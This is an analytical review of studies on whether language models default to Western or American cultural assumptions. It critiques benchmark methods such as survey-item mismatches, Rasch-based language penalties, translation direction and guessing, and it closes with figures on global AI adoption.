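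The paper's measure of how much the location line helped each culture appears to have the same problem. By this measure, the British answer gained 44 to 58 points, but it started at about 55%, so it could have gained at most about 45.

Models still served users in Northern Nigeria much worse than users in Britain after both had stated where they lived. Arora and colleagues attribute this to "prior stickiness", meaning that the model keeps to its default. But they measure stickiness only as the share of times the model didn't pick the local answer, and a model that lacks information about what people in Northern Nigeria eat for breakfast would get the same score. Some of the non-local answers may also be correct, since people in West Java can eat eggs for breakfast too.

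One level of the test states the user's location and another gives the relevant facts, but no level gives both. A prompt with both would separate ignorance from stickiness. If the model switched from toast to porridge for the user in West Java, it had lacked the fact, but if it still chose toast, it would be fair to call its default sticky.

### Advice on family and work

Barkin became interested in the subject after a friend in Indonesia asked ChatGPT about a family dispute. It answered in perfect Indonesian, advising him to put his own preferences first and to consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Multiple-choice questions about breakfast can't measure how often models give this kind of advice.

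In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas. In one, the user's family is planning for them to marry a suitable person they feel nothing for. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while their ageing parents need support. For nine countries, the study posed each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, it posed each dilemma only in English, with no country mentioned. This produced 840 replies.

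Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family or community first) to 5 (strongly individualist, putting the person's own choice first), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata then matched each dilemma to a World Values Survey question, converted each country's average answer to the same scale, and subtracted it from the rating. On average, the ratings were 0.76 points higher than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata concludes that all three models consistently gave Western-style advice that was too individualist for the countries concerned.

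The table gives averages calculated from the paper's published scores. A few differ by a hundredth or two from the gaps the paper reports because of rounding.

| Users from | Rating of the advice | Survey score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
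| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The paper names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps, but Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India. The judges rated the advice to Indian users as almost exactly balanced, so it counts as too individualist only because India's survey score is low.

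Americans and Germans also received advice more individualist than their survey scores, by nearly as much as the average user. This is probably because the two scales have no common zero, rather than because the advice was foreign to them. A judge's 4 describes the tone of a reply, while a survey score of 4 describes where a country's average falls among the possible answers to a different question, so a difference of zero doesn't necessarily mean a good fit. Using the American difference as the zero point would also be arbitrary, though no more so than the paper's choice, and it would reduce the overall mean from +0.76 to about +0.1.

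### The survey questions behind the scores

A more basic problem with the survey scores is that four of the five question numbers the paper gives belong to other questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Dilemmas | Topic according to the paper | What the question with that number asks |
|---|---|---|
| Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage | Divorce (Q45) | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
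| Career against parents' wishes; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor | Authority (Q71) | Confidence in the government |
| Eldest child moving abroad; reporting a relative to the authorities | Obedience (Q31) | Whether men make better business executives |
| Woman's career after marriage | Gender (Q75) | Confidence in universities |
| Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event | Religion (Q6) | Importance of religion |

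The paper's scores suggest that it used the wrong data, rather than using the right data and printing the wrong numbers. In the World Values Survey (2024) data for the United States, 55% of people said that greater respect for authority would be a good thing and 12% said it would be bad. That works out at 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to the paper's US "divorce" score of 2.10. In the World Values Survey (2023) data for Japan, 81% said it would be a bad thing, which works out at about 4.6. The paper gives Japan 5.00, the highest score of its ten countries.

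According to the paper, a score of 5.00 means that a country's average is at the end of the answer scale. Japan's average could only be there if every Japanese respondent had called greater respect for authority a bad thing. It seems more likely that the calculation stretched the scale so that the most extreme country in the data scored 5.

So the audit probably compared advice about arranged marriage with opinions about authority, and advice about a wife's career with confidence in universities. The second comparison produced the largest gap of any dilemma, +1.85, which the paper presents as evidence that the models are especially individualist about gender. Even the intended questions would have matched the dilemmas only loosely, since someone can accept divorce in general and still want a friend to stay married.

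The result for Japan depends heavily on these scores. Jeripity Venkata cites surveys showing that the Japanese are more individualist than their group-minded stereotype, and argues that models rely on this outdated stereotype. The survey scores even rank Japan as more individualist than the United States, although the studies that Henrich and colleagues cited put Americans first. Japan scores 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no advice could have come out as too individualist. Nigeria scores between 1.00 and 1.09 on the same four, so almost any advice comes out as too individualist. The judges rated the models' advice to Japanese users about the same as their advice to Mexican and Chinese users, though the models may well stereotype Japan.

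The two judges' ratings agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58), and both judges are language models that may share the leanings of the models they rated. Their instructions included the user's country but not the dilemma, so they could have rated the same words as more collectivist when the country listed was Japan.

A third of the prompts for Nigeria contained no sign of Nigeria. English was the local language, so the local-language prompts that named no country were identical to the American ones. The judges rated the replies almost the same, at 4.17 for Nigeria and 4.23 for the United States. But the two countries' survey scores differ, so the replies came out 2.12 points too individualist for Nigerians and 0.65 too individualist for Americans. Leaving these prompts out lowers Nigeria's difference only to about +1.72, so they don't explain why Nigeria is at the top of the table.

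Comparing the versions of each dilemma with one another does not rely on the survey. When Nigerian users stated their country, the average rating fell from 4.17 to 3.77. In the local language, stating the country lowered the average from 3.95 to 3.50 for China and from 4.05 to 3.52 for Mexico. It changed the average very little for Russia and Germany, and raised it from 4.10 to 4.27 for Brazil. Each average covers only 30 replies, but these comparisons are better evidence than the +0.76. They show that advice moved toward family and community for some countries, but not whether people there would prefer that advice.

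Researchers could test whether advice fits a country by asking people from that country to rate the replies, or to advise a friend facing the same dilemmas, so that both sides of the comparison use the same scale.

### Language and country as separate cues

In the audit, once the user had stated a country, the language of the prompt made almost no difference on average (3.74 in the local language and 3.71 in English). Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language, and Gemini's was slightly more individualist. Both differences were about 0.14 points, too small to be convincing given that the paper tested three models.

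Other studies find that language is an unreliable cue. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested whether models describe the symptoms of depression as people in different cultures do. Switching to the local language improved the match in only 15 of 30 settings and had no significant effect overall. The match improved for DeepSeek's model and worsened for GPT's. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models' moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt, but the changes only partly matched known differences between cultures.

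Naming a country in the prompt works better, at least on value questionnaires. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models Hofstede's survey. Most models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no culture, and seven of the eight moved closer to a country when the prompt named it. The models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of them came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

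The prompt's language and a named country can also overlap as cues. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) measured how far models' answers were from those of Americans and Chinese people. Naming the country reduced the total distance by 18.7% when the prompts were in English but by only 4.9% when they were in Chinese. Most of the improvement in English came from naming China. A prompt in Chinese already suggests China, so naming it adds less. Even without naming China, prompting in Chinese brought GPT-4.1 close to Chinese people's answers.

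How the question is framed can matter as much as either cue. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) compared the answers that an AI system called JEV gave for imaginary Saudis, for imaginary Americans and for nobody in particular. The answers for nobody in particular were closer to the American ones in 15 of 16 combinations of language and format, though distinct from both. The exception was a question in Arabic about an unspecified third person, where the answers fell about halfway between the two.

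Telling a model the user's country mostly fixes the failure that Barkin noticed with *malu*, where the model has learned the relevant facts but doesn't use them. It helps a lot when the task is only to recognise a Turkish city, and much less when the task requires knowledge of what people in Northern Nigeria do. It can't supply facts that the model never learned, and it tends to make answers for a country more alike, so a user whose life is unusual for that country may be no better off. Users who never think to say where they live still get the default. If Barkin's friend had told ChatGPT that he was Indonesian, he might have got advice about keeping the peace, but that advice could still have been wrong for his family.

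## Separating cultural bias from general accuracy

Telugu is a language of southern India with tens of millions of speakers. If a model correctly answers 45% of questions about Telugu culture in Telugu, and 70% of questions about American culture in English, cultural bias may explain the gap. The model may have learned less about Telugu culture, or it may give American answers even when it can produce the Telugu ones. But a model with no cultural bias could also score lower in Telugu because it processes the language poorly, the Telugu questions are harder, or a translator garbled them.

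### What the questions are about

Many published scores for languages other than English come from translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, including American law and history. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 people label 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject, to find out how much of the test depends on culture. A question counted as culture-sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect, and otherwise as culture-agnostic. By majority vote, 28% of the questions were culture-sensitive.

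The label can mislead because 86.5% of the culture tags went to Western culture, and about three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States. A good score on these questions in Telugu therefore mainly shows that a model can answer questions about the United States in Telugu.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions in each of 42 languages, then ranked them again on the culture-agnostic and culture-sensitive questions separately. The culture-agnostic rankings differed from the overall rankings by an average of 3.4 changes of rank per language, adding up to 3.7 places. The culture-sensitive rankings differed by an average of 5.7 changes, adding up to 7.3 places. The researchers conclude that translated MMLU distorts the rankings, and recommend reporting results for the two kinds of question separately.

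The recommendation is sensible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. Culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them can't differ much from the full ranking. A random 28% of the questions would also have reordered the models somewhat, and nobody measured by how much. The two sets also differ in subject. STEM subjects supply 45% of the culture-agnostic questions but 2.9% of the culture-sensitive ones, while the humanities supply 10% of the culture-agnostic questions and 56% of the culture-sensitive ones. A model that is better at philosophy than at physics will therefore rise in the culture-sensitive ranking, regardless of what it knows about any culture.

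Models can score higher or lower on culture-sensitive questions than on other questions, depending on the mix. Across the 2,850 questions, they scored higher on the culture-sensitive ones, probably because they do better in the humanities. On a smaller set with 200 questions of each kind per language, they scored lower on the culture-sensitive ones. Cohere's *Global MMLU* page describes a newer version of this smaller set that covers 23 languages.

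Some tests are hard because their makers removed the easy questions. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,610 questions about everyday situations in 51 countries and regions. If more than one of three models could answer a draft question, annotators tried to make it harder, for example by replacing "Hong Kong" with the name of a hiking trail there. The researchers also dropped every question that all 15 of their model set-ups got right. The best set-up scored 44%, but a test built this way can't show how often models get ordinary cultural questions wrong. If annotators found it easier to write hard questions about some countries than others, the scores aren't a fair comparison between countries either.

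Translation adds its own errors. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, point out that one mistranslated option changes a multiple-choice question, since a wrong option may become right or the right one may disappear. They cite a machine-translated set of European tests in which up to 2.3% of some translations contained errors. The rate varied by language, so translation alone can make a model look worse in one language than in another. Even a correct translation may contain stiff phrases carried over from the original, which researchers call translationese.

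### Asking about each culture in two languages

A test can separate a question's language from its subject by asking about the same culture in more than one language. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, using short questions about everyday life, such as the age at which children start preschool. In their Dual Evaluation framework, a model might get the preschool question about the United States and about China, in both English and Chinese. They used 500 questions for each combination of language and place.

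The eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, generally did better on questions about a culture when asked in that culture's language. On average, they scored 8.8 percentage points higher than in English on questions about China and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English, partly because one of the models was trained on little or no Persian.

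Most models also answered questions about the United States more accurately than questions about other places, even when asked in the other place's language. In Spanish, Llama 3 8B scored 74.5% on questions about the United States and 58.9% on questions about Spain. Both sets were in Spanish, so weak Spanish can't explain the difference. The questions about Spain may have been harder, even though both sets came from the same templates, because the same question can have an obvious answer in one country and several disputed ones in another. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap was only one point.

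A model's Chinese is usually weaker than its English, so the 8.8 points may understate how much the Chinese language helps with questions about China. To correct for this, researchers need to measure the model's proficiency in each language with questions that require no local knowledge. They can't use the American questions, because English may help with those just as Chinese helps with questions about China.

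### Subtracting the language penalty

*The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete solution so far. The study tested 79 models in 13 languages on two sets of multiple-choice questions, one culture-agnostic and one local. The 2,058 culture-agnostic questions came from Global-MMLU. The local questions came mostly from tests written in the local language, and native speakers confirmed that these questions required local knowledge. Each model answered every question in English and in the local language.

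The obvious next step would be to subtract percentages, but a percentage point doesn't have the same value everywhere on the scale. A fall from 95% to 85% doubles the odds against a correct answer and more, while a fall from 55% to 45% changes them much less. The researchers therefore used the Rasch model, a standard method for scoring exams, which gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

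P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The same drop of 1.22 in ability lowers a 95% chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, to 85%, and a 50% chance by 27 points, to 23%.

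Zhang and colleagues gave each model four abilities for each local language, one for each combination of question set and language. They assumed that a question's difficulty stays the same in translation. When the same model answers the same question in Telugu and in English, b then cancels out of the difference:

(θ_Telugu − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_Telugu − θ_English

A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Adding the same number to all of them would change nothing, so the researchers set the average difficulty to zero. They then calculated three gaps:

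GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions

LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures the general penalty for using the local language. LocalGap combines this penalty with any advantage the language gives on local subjects. Subtracting one from the other should leave only the advantage.

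The table shows averages for four groups of languages, ordered from least to most digital text and data. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

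For Telugu and Nepali, the observed gap minus the general penalty is −0.27 − (−1.22) = +0.95. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a local question correctly in English, which is 0.85 in log-odds. The general penalty would lower this to 0.85 − 1.22 = −0.37, or a 41% chance in the local language. The observed gap lowers it only to 0.85 − 0.27 = 0.58, or 64%. The drop from English is therefore 6 percentage points instead of the expected 29.

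KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the model-language combinations the researchers highlight, often where LocalGap was negative. They conclude that the local language usually gives better access to local knowledge, but that weak proficiency in the language hides this. The four commercial models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had some of the smallest language penalties. Even without correcting for proficiency, these models answered local questions better in the local language than in English in most cases.

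KnowledgeGap also varied with where a model was built. It was 0.70 higher in Chinese for Chinese models than for other models, and 0.30 higher in French for French models. Extra training on one language had less consistent effects. It reduced the general penalty for all five models that had received it, but their KnowledgeGap was above the average for ordinary models only in Greek and Polish, and slightly below it in Persian and Arabic.

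KnowledgeGap compares two ways of reaching what a model knows about a culture. The name is a little misleading, because the number doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that knows very few facts about Telugu festivals could still have a large positive KnowledgeGap if it recalls those facts more easily in Telugu. The comparison also can't show whether the model knows more about the United States than about southern India.

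### Do the assumptions hold?

The Rasch model does not account for guessing, so it could produce a positive KnowledgeGap where no advantage exists. Suppose a model knows 60% of the culture-agnostic answers in English and guesses the rest from four options, so it scores 70%. In Telugu it can use only half of what it knows, so it scores 47.5%. It knows 30% of the local answers in English and again loses half of them in Telugu, so it scores 47.5% in English and 36% in Telugu. The model knows nothing in Telugu that it doesn't know in English, but the formulas produce a GlobalGap of about −0.95, a LocalGap of about −0.46 and a KnowledgeGap of nearly +0.5. The penalty looks smaller on the local questions only because the model knew fewer of those answers to begin with.

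Guessing could therefore account for much of the advantage in the table, especially for models that do poorly on the local questions. It can't explain why many models did better in Chinese or French than in English, because guessing would shrink a penalty but not reverse it.

The direction of translation might affect KnowledgeGap. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into Telugu, and the local questions from Telugu into English. Errors in the Telugu translations make GlobalGap more negative, and errors in the English translations make LocalGap more positive, both of which raise KnowledgeGap.

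Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions and rejected poor ones, up to 7% in Nepali. The other translations came unchanged from Global-MMLU, where the Nepali translations are machine translations and volunteers corrected only some of the Telugu ones. The two languages with the largest KnowledgeGap therefore have some of the least reliable translations. Still, errors would have to be very common to explain the whole result. If one question in ten became unanswerable in translation and the model guessed, a score of 70% would fall to 65.5%, a change of about 0.2 in log-odds, compared with a gap of 0.95 for Telugu and Nepali.

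Even a good translation can change a question's difficulty. It may explain a term that the original only names, which makes the question easier, or turn a familiar name into an unfamiliar spelling, which makes it harder. The native speakers judged whether someone could answer the question from the English version alone, but they didn't measure whether people found both versions equally hard.

Subtracting GlobalGap from LocalGap is also valid only if weak Telugu lowers accuracy equally on both kinds of question. That seems doubtful, because 61% of the culture-agnostic questions are about science, technology, engineering, maths or medicine. A model may have seen very few Telugu texts on econometrics or anatomy but many on films, festivals and state politics. If so, its Telugu is weaker on the culture-agnostic questions, and the subtraction overcorrects for weak Telugu on the local ones. The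 resulting difference would look like better access to cultural knowledge but would come from vocabulary.

Another difference between the two sets probably works in the opposite direction. Only the local questions began with a phrase such as "In India". The phrase adds little to a question in Telugu, which already suggests India, but may help a model more when the question is in English. That would lower LocalGap and may have made the measured advantage too small.

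Zhang and colleagues kept only models that scored above 35% on every set of questions, because the gaps mean little for a model that is mostly guessing. This is reasonable, but it limits the result to models that work moderately well in the language. The result doesn't cover the small models that some people run on cheap devices, which may fail in Telugu simply because they can't read it. The cut-off also barely reduces the problem of guessing, since all four scores in the invented example are above 35%.

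Some estimates rest on few questions, such as 73 local questions for Japanese, 75 for Polish and 129 for Telugu. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because the direction is consistent across 13 languages, but translation in opposite directions and guessing could affect all 13 in the same way. The finding that the local language helps is therefore fairly convincing for the strongest models in languages such as Chinese and French, where it appears without correction, but it depends much more on the assumptions for Telugu and Nepali.

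### Does an English article help?

Models may know some local facts mainly because someone has written about them in English. *WikiOriginQA* (Haneda, Kishinami and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Wikipedia. It assumed that a subject belongs to the culture in whose language its first Wikipedia article appeared, so a hot spring whose first article was in Japanese counts as Japanese. A manual check found that 96 of the 108 subjects counted as Japanese did come from Japan. GPT-5 wrote a question about each subject, and the researchers translated the questions into English to reduce the effect of a model's language proficiency.

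GPT-5 answered 27% of the Japanese questions correctly, compared with 65% of the questions whose subjects first appeared in English. It scored 52% on the Japanese subjects that also had an English article, but there were only 19 of these. The published figures imply a score of about 21% on the other 89.

This fits the idea that knowledge reaches models through English, but fame could explain it equally well. A Japanese painter who is famous enough for an English article probably also has a longer Japanese one and more mentions elsewhere. Haneda and colleagues acknowledge that the questions without an English article may simply be harder. Comparing subjects whose Japanese articles are equally long and popular, but which differ in whether they have an English article, would help separate the two explanations.

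The researchers also asked GPT-5 the questions in their original languages. In Japanese, it still did better on subjects with an English article, scoring 68% on those and 37% overall. In Afrikaans, the gap almost disappeared, with 46% on those subjects and 43% overall, compared with 54% and 41% when the questions were translated into English.

GPT-5 seems to know more about Japan in Japanese than in English, which would agree with Zhang and colleagues. But part of this difference comes from the scoring. The answer to one question was the river 不老川, which was machine-translated in the answer key as "Ageless River". GPT-5 gave the river's actual name, Furo River, and was marked wrong. A manual check of the 79 answers marked wrong found 14 that should have been accepted, most of them rejected because of spelling. Counting these as correct would raise the English score from 27% to about 40%,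 which is higher than the automatic score in Japanese.

In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid facts that models could pick up from English. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in 11 languages from local sources, and 21 models answered in their own words, which leaves much less room for guessing. The researchers looked for direct English evidence for the answers to the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. This matters when comparing scores with those from WikiOriginQA. If models know local facts better when those facts also appear in English, a test made almost entirely of facts that don't will produce low scores by design.

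In one experiment, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. A general language penalty could have outweighed the advantage of local languages, but the penalty can't be subtracted because MSQA has no culture-agnostic questions. With web search, the models scored 25.9 in the original language and 25.8 in English.

Among the models also tested on SimpleQA, a test of general facts in English, Qwen3.5-Plus fell from second place to eighth on MSQA, and GPT-5.2 rose from seventh to third. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a fluent model need not understand a culture. That is surely true, but the two tests also differ in difficulty and subject, which could also explain the changes in rank. Difficulty also varies among MSQA's languages. The Japanese questions include more deep history, while the Thai and Portuguese sets lean toward easier questions, so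 a lower score in Japanese than in Thai doesn't show that a model knows less about Japan than about Thailand.

MSQA reports wrong answers and non-answers separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, 68%, and was wrong 30% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 was correct only 40% of the time but also wrong least often, at 22%, because it gave no definite answer to 39% of the questions. Its combined score, which penalises both wrong answers and non-answers, was 11 in Chinese and 17 in Thai, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 44 and 51. The newer model is unlikely to have lost most of its predecessor's knowledge of China, so it probably declined to answer more often in those languages. A reader who saw only the combined scores might wrongly conclude that it was less knowledgeable.

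### What a knowledge score leaves out

Even a perfect test of cultural knowledge would not measure a model's default preferences. Such tests name or imply a country and accept one answer, so GPT-4o would pass a test on the color of Japanese pumpkins even though it answered "orange" when the question named no country.

Measuring preference requires questions with several valid answers, as in DiSCo, and a check that the model knows all of those answers. Researchers could first ask each question about each place by name, keep only the questions the model answers correctly for every place, and then ask those again without naming a place.

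Preference and proficiency are even harder to separate in open-ended advice. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education that mentioned no culture. Five small and medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5 and consistently rated those in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew lower than the others.

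The judge might have given lower scores to any answer in Hindi, so Jain and Chopra swapped the languages. English answers translated into Hindi scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English. The scores therefore seem to reflect the content of the answers and not just their language.

The cultural setting changed too. The researchers translated every answer into English and had the judge sort it into one of six categories: English or Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish. The judge placed most answers in the category associated with their original language. This suggests that the models localised their advice, which is often what a user would want. But there was no category for advice that fits anywhere, so the judge had to assign general advice on saving money to some culture, perhaps because of a currency or a turn of phrase.

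Jain and Chopra conclude that changing the cultural context affects answer quality. Their experiment shows that context and quality both change with the language, but not that one causes the other. A model that writes poor Hindi would give worse answers in Hindi even if it assumed the same setting as in English. Asking in English on behalf of a user in India would change the setting but not the language, which would show whether the setting alone lowers quality.

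*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether models apply cultural knowledge without being asked for it. Native speakers from ten countries helped choose customs that outsiders often break, such as the Turkish taboo on throwing bread away or the association of chrysanthemums with death in France. Each question has a short version about the user's mistaken plan and a longer version in which the same mistake is a small detail in a larger task. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, pointed out the problem 83% of the time in the short version and 50% in the longer one. Every model did worse on the longer version.

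Missing knowledge can't explain most of that drop, because the customs were the same. The drop may not come from a Western preference either, since models could overlook a small detail in any culture. The models did best on American customs, at 70% in the longer version, and worst on Indian and Turkish ones, at 38% and 39%. But each country appeared in only one language, so weak Hindi could account for some of India's low score. When the language of the prompts was changed, the models noticed more problems in English than in the non-European languages, but fewer than in the European ones.

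The other half of the test measures whether models refuse to help with harmful requests. Several models built for particular countries seemed safe because they rarely gave harmful help, but many of their replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Of the seven local models that gave harmful help less than 35% of the time, four produced more of these replies than proper refusals. Choi and colleagues use the term "comprehension-masked safety" for cases where models appear cautious because they haven't understood the request.

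The same mistake could easily distort research on cultural defaults. A model that doesn't understand a question in Swahili may give a vague answer that mentions no country, and a researcher looking for American assumptions would find none. To avoid this in their cultural test, Choi and colleagues based the score only on answers that engaged with the situation. They also found that including the other answers barely changed the ranking of the local models.

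### Controls for a sound study

To find out why a model does badly on questions about Telugu culture, researchers would need several controls at once:

1. **Two sets of questions from the same kind of source.** Questions from Telugu exams on local history and on physics, for example, would both start in Telugu, so any translation would run in the same direction. The culture-agnostic set should also include everyday subjects, since technical vocabulary may carry a larger penalty.
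2. **People who answer both versions.** If bilingual Telugu speakers do equally well on a question in Telugu and in English, the translation has probably kept its difficulty. Their scores would also show whether the local questions are harder than the others.
3. **No selection against models.** Researchers shouldn't remove questions because current models find them easy, or should at least report the results before and after they do.
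4. **An allowance for guessing.** Free-form answers reduce the problem, if the scoring accepts alternative names and spellings. For multiple-choice questions, the statistical model should include the chance of a lucky guess.
5. **Separate counts of failures.** Wrong answers, refusals and incoherent replies have different causes. Results for weak models belong in the report too, even if the researchers leave them out of the main average.
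6. **Language and country varied separately.** The model should get each question in Telugu and in English, with and without a statement that the user lives in India.
7. **A separate test of preference.** Its questions should have several valid answers, all of which the model has shown that it knows.
8. **Several wordings and repeated runs.** As with value surveys, a difference between cultures should be larger than the noise from rewording and repetition before anyone tries to explain it.

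## How a few models' defaults reach users worldwide

Researchers usually test a model by sending it a bare question, but most people reach the same model through a product, which can change the answer they get. The simplest such product is a company's own chat app, such as ChatGPT, which puts hidden instructions before the user's message and may add notes from earlier conversations. If the notes mention that the user lives in Jakarta, the model has a strong cue that the test prompt lacked. Without such a cue, the user probably gets something close to the default that researchers measure.

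Other routes are harder to see. Phone makers such as Samsung and HONOR now present AI features as standard, according to Reframed's *Microsoft says South Africa's AI adoption is growing*. An owner who never chooses a chatbot may still use the one the manufacturer chose. Email programs and word processors offer to draft a reply or polish a paragraph. People who use these features rarely say where they live, so the text on the screen is usually the model's only cue to their location.

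A local company can also rent a foreign model, or download an open one, and sell the result under its own name. A Kenyan bank's customers may be talking to an American or Chinese model without knowing it. The bank can tell the model to assume its users are in Kenya and supply it with Kenyan rules, which could make the product less Western than the original model, but the model still falls back on its defaults for anything the bank didn't think to cover.

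### Counting the users

The broadest adoption figures come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft starts with anonymised usage data from more than a billion Windows devices, as Campus Technology explains in *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). It then adjusts the data for other kinds of device, phone use, internet access and population.

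Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts AI adoption among the world's working-age population at 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
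| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

The Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) notes in its article on the second-quarter figures that the Global North means rich industrial countries and includes Japan and South Korea. It is therefore not the same as the West. Rates also vary widely within a region, from 64.3% in Singapore to 13.4% in Thailand. The United States, where companies build most of the leading models, ranks 21st at 33.0%, behind France at 49.6%.

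The lower rate in the South can give the wrong idea of where the users are. If w is the North's share of the world's working-age people, the second-quarter figures require

28.8w + 16.2(1 − w) = 18.8

so w is about 0.21. The North then contributes about 5.9 of the 18.8 points and the South the other 12.9. By Microsoft's own figures, about two thirds of the people who use generative AI live in the Global South. Many of them are in China and use Chinese products, but even without China the South would have about half the world's users.

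A rough check suggests that these estimates may be low. The world has about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, and 18.8% of that is 1 billion. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users for ChatGPT alone. The two companies may be counting different ages and periods, but Microsoft's total should also include everyone who uses only DeepSeek, Gemini or another rival.

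### Is the gap growing or closing?

Microsoft describes a widening gap between North and South, while OpenAI writes that "the adoption gap is closing". They measure different things, so both can be right.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) compares each region's weekly users with its own total in July 2023. By that measure, use grew fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that score low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy. A country that starts with few users can grow fast and still fall further behind. If the share of people using AI rises from 1% to 5% in one country and from 10% to 30% in another, the first has grown fivefold and the second threefold, but the gap has widened from 9 percentage points to 25. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Microsoft's figures for North and South both rose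 by about 5% of their earlier level, and the gap widened by half a percentage point.

The claim that the gap is closing rests on a ranking of countries by messages per person, in which Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in the second quarter. A ranking gives the order of countries but not the size of the differences between them. This one also doesn't show how many users each country has. In February 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users in India at 100 million, which makes India one of its largest markets, though that is only about 7% of the population.

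The number of people matters more to the spread of defaults than either gap does. OpenAI reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of those languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, which indicate a user's country as poorly as French does.

### Why better language support spreads a default

Language also holds back adoption. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower AI use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

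Improvements in AI models' Korean may have increased their use in South Korea. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). The share of Koreans using generative AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft attributes the growth to better Korean, government policy and a craze for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, but the figures don't separate the effects of the three.

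If better Korean did attract users, the model they came to may still have had the same defaults. Microsoft supports its case for Asia as a whole with a test that asks the same knowledge questions in 14 languages. A model can do very well on such a test and still answer a Korean's question with American assumptions. Similarly, Takase and Honda found that skill in Japanese and knowledge of Japan come from different data. Fluent Korean may also make a foreign assumption harder to notice, because users have less reason to be careful than when the Korean is clumsy.

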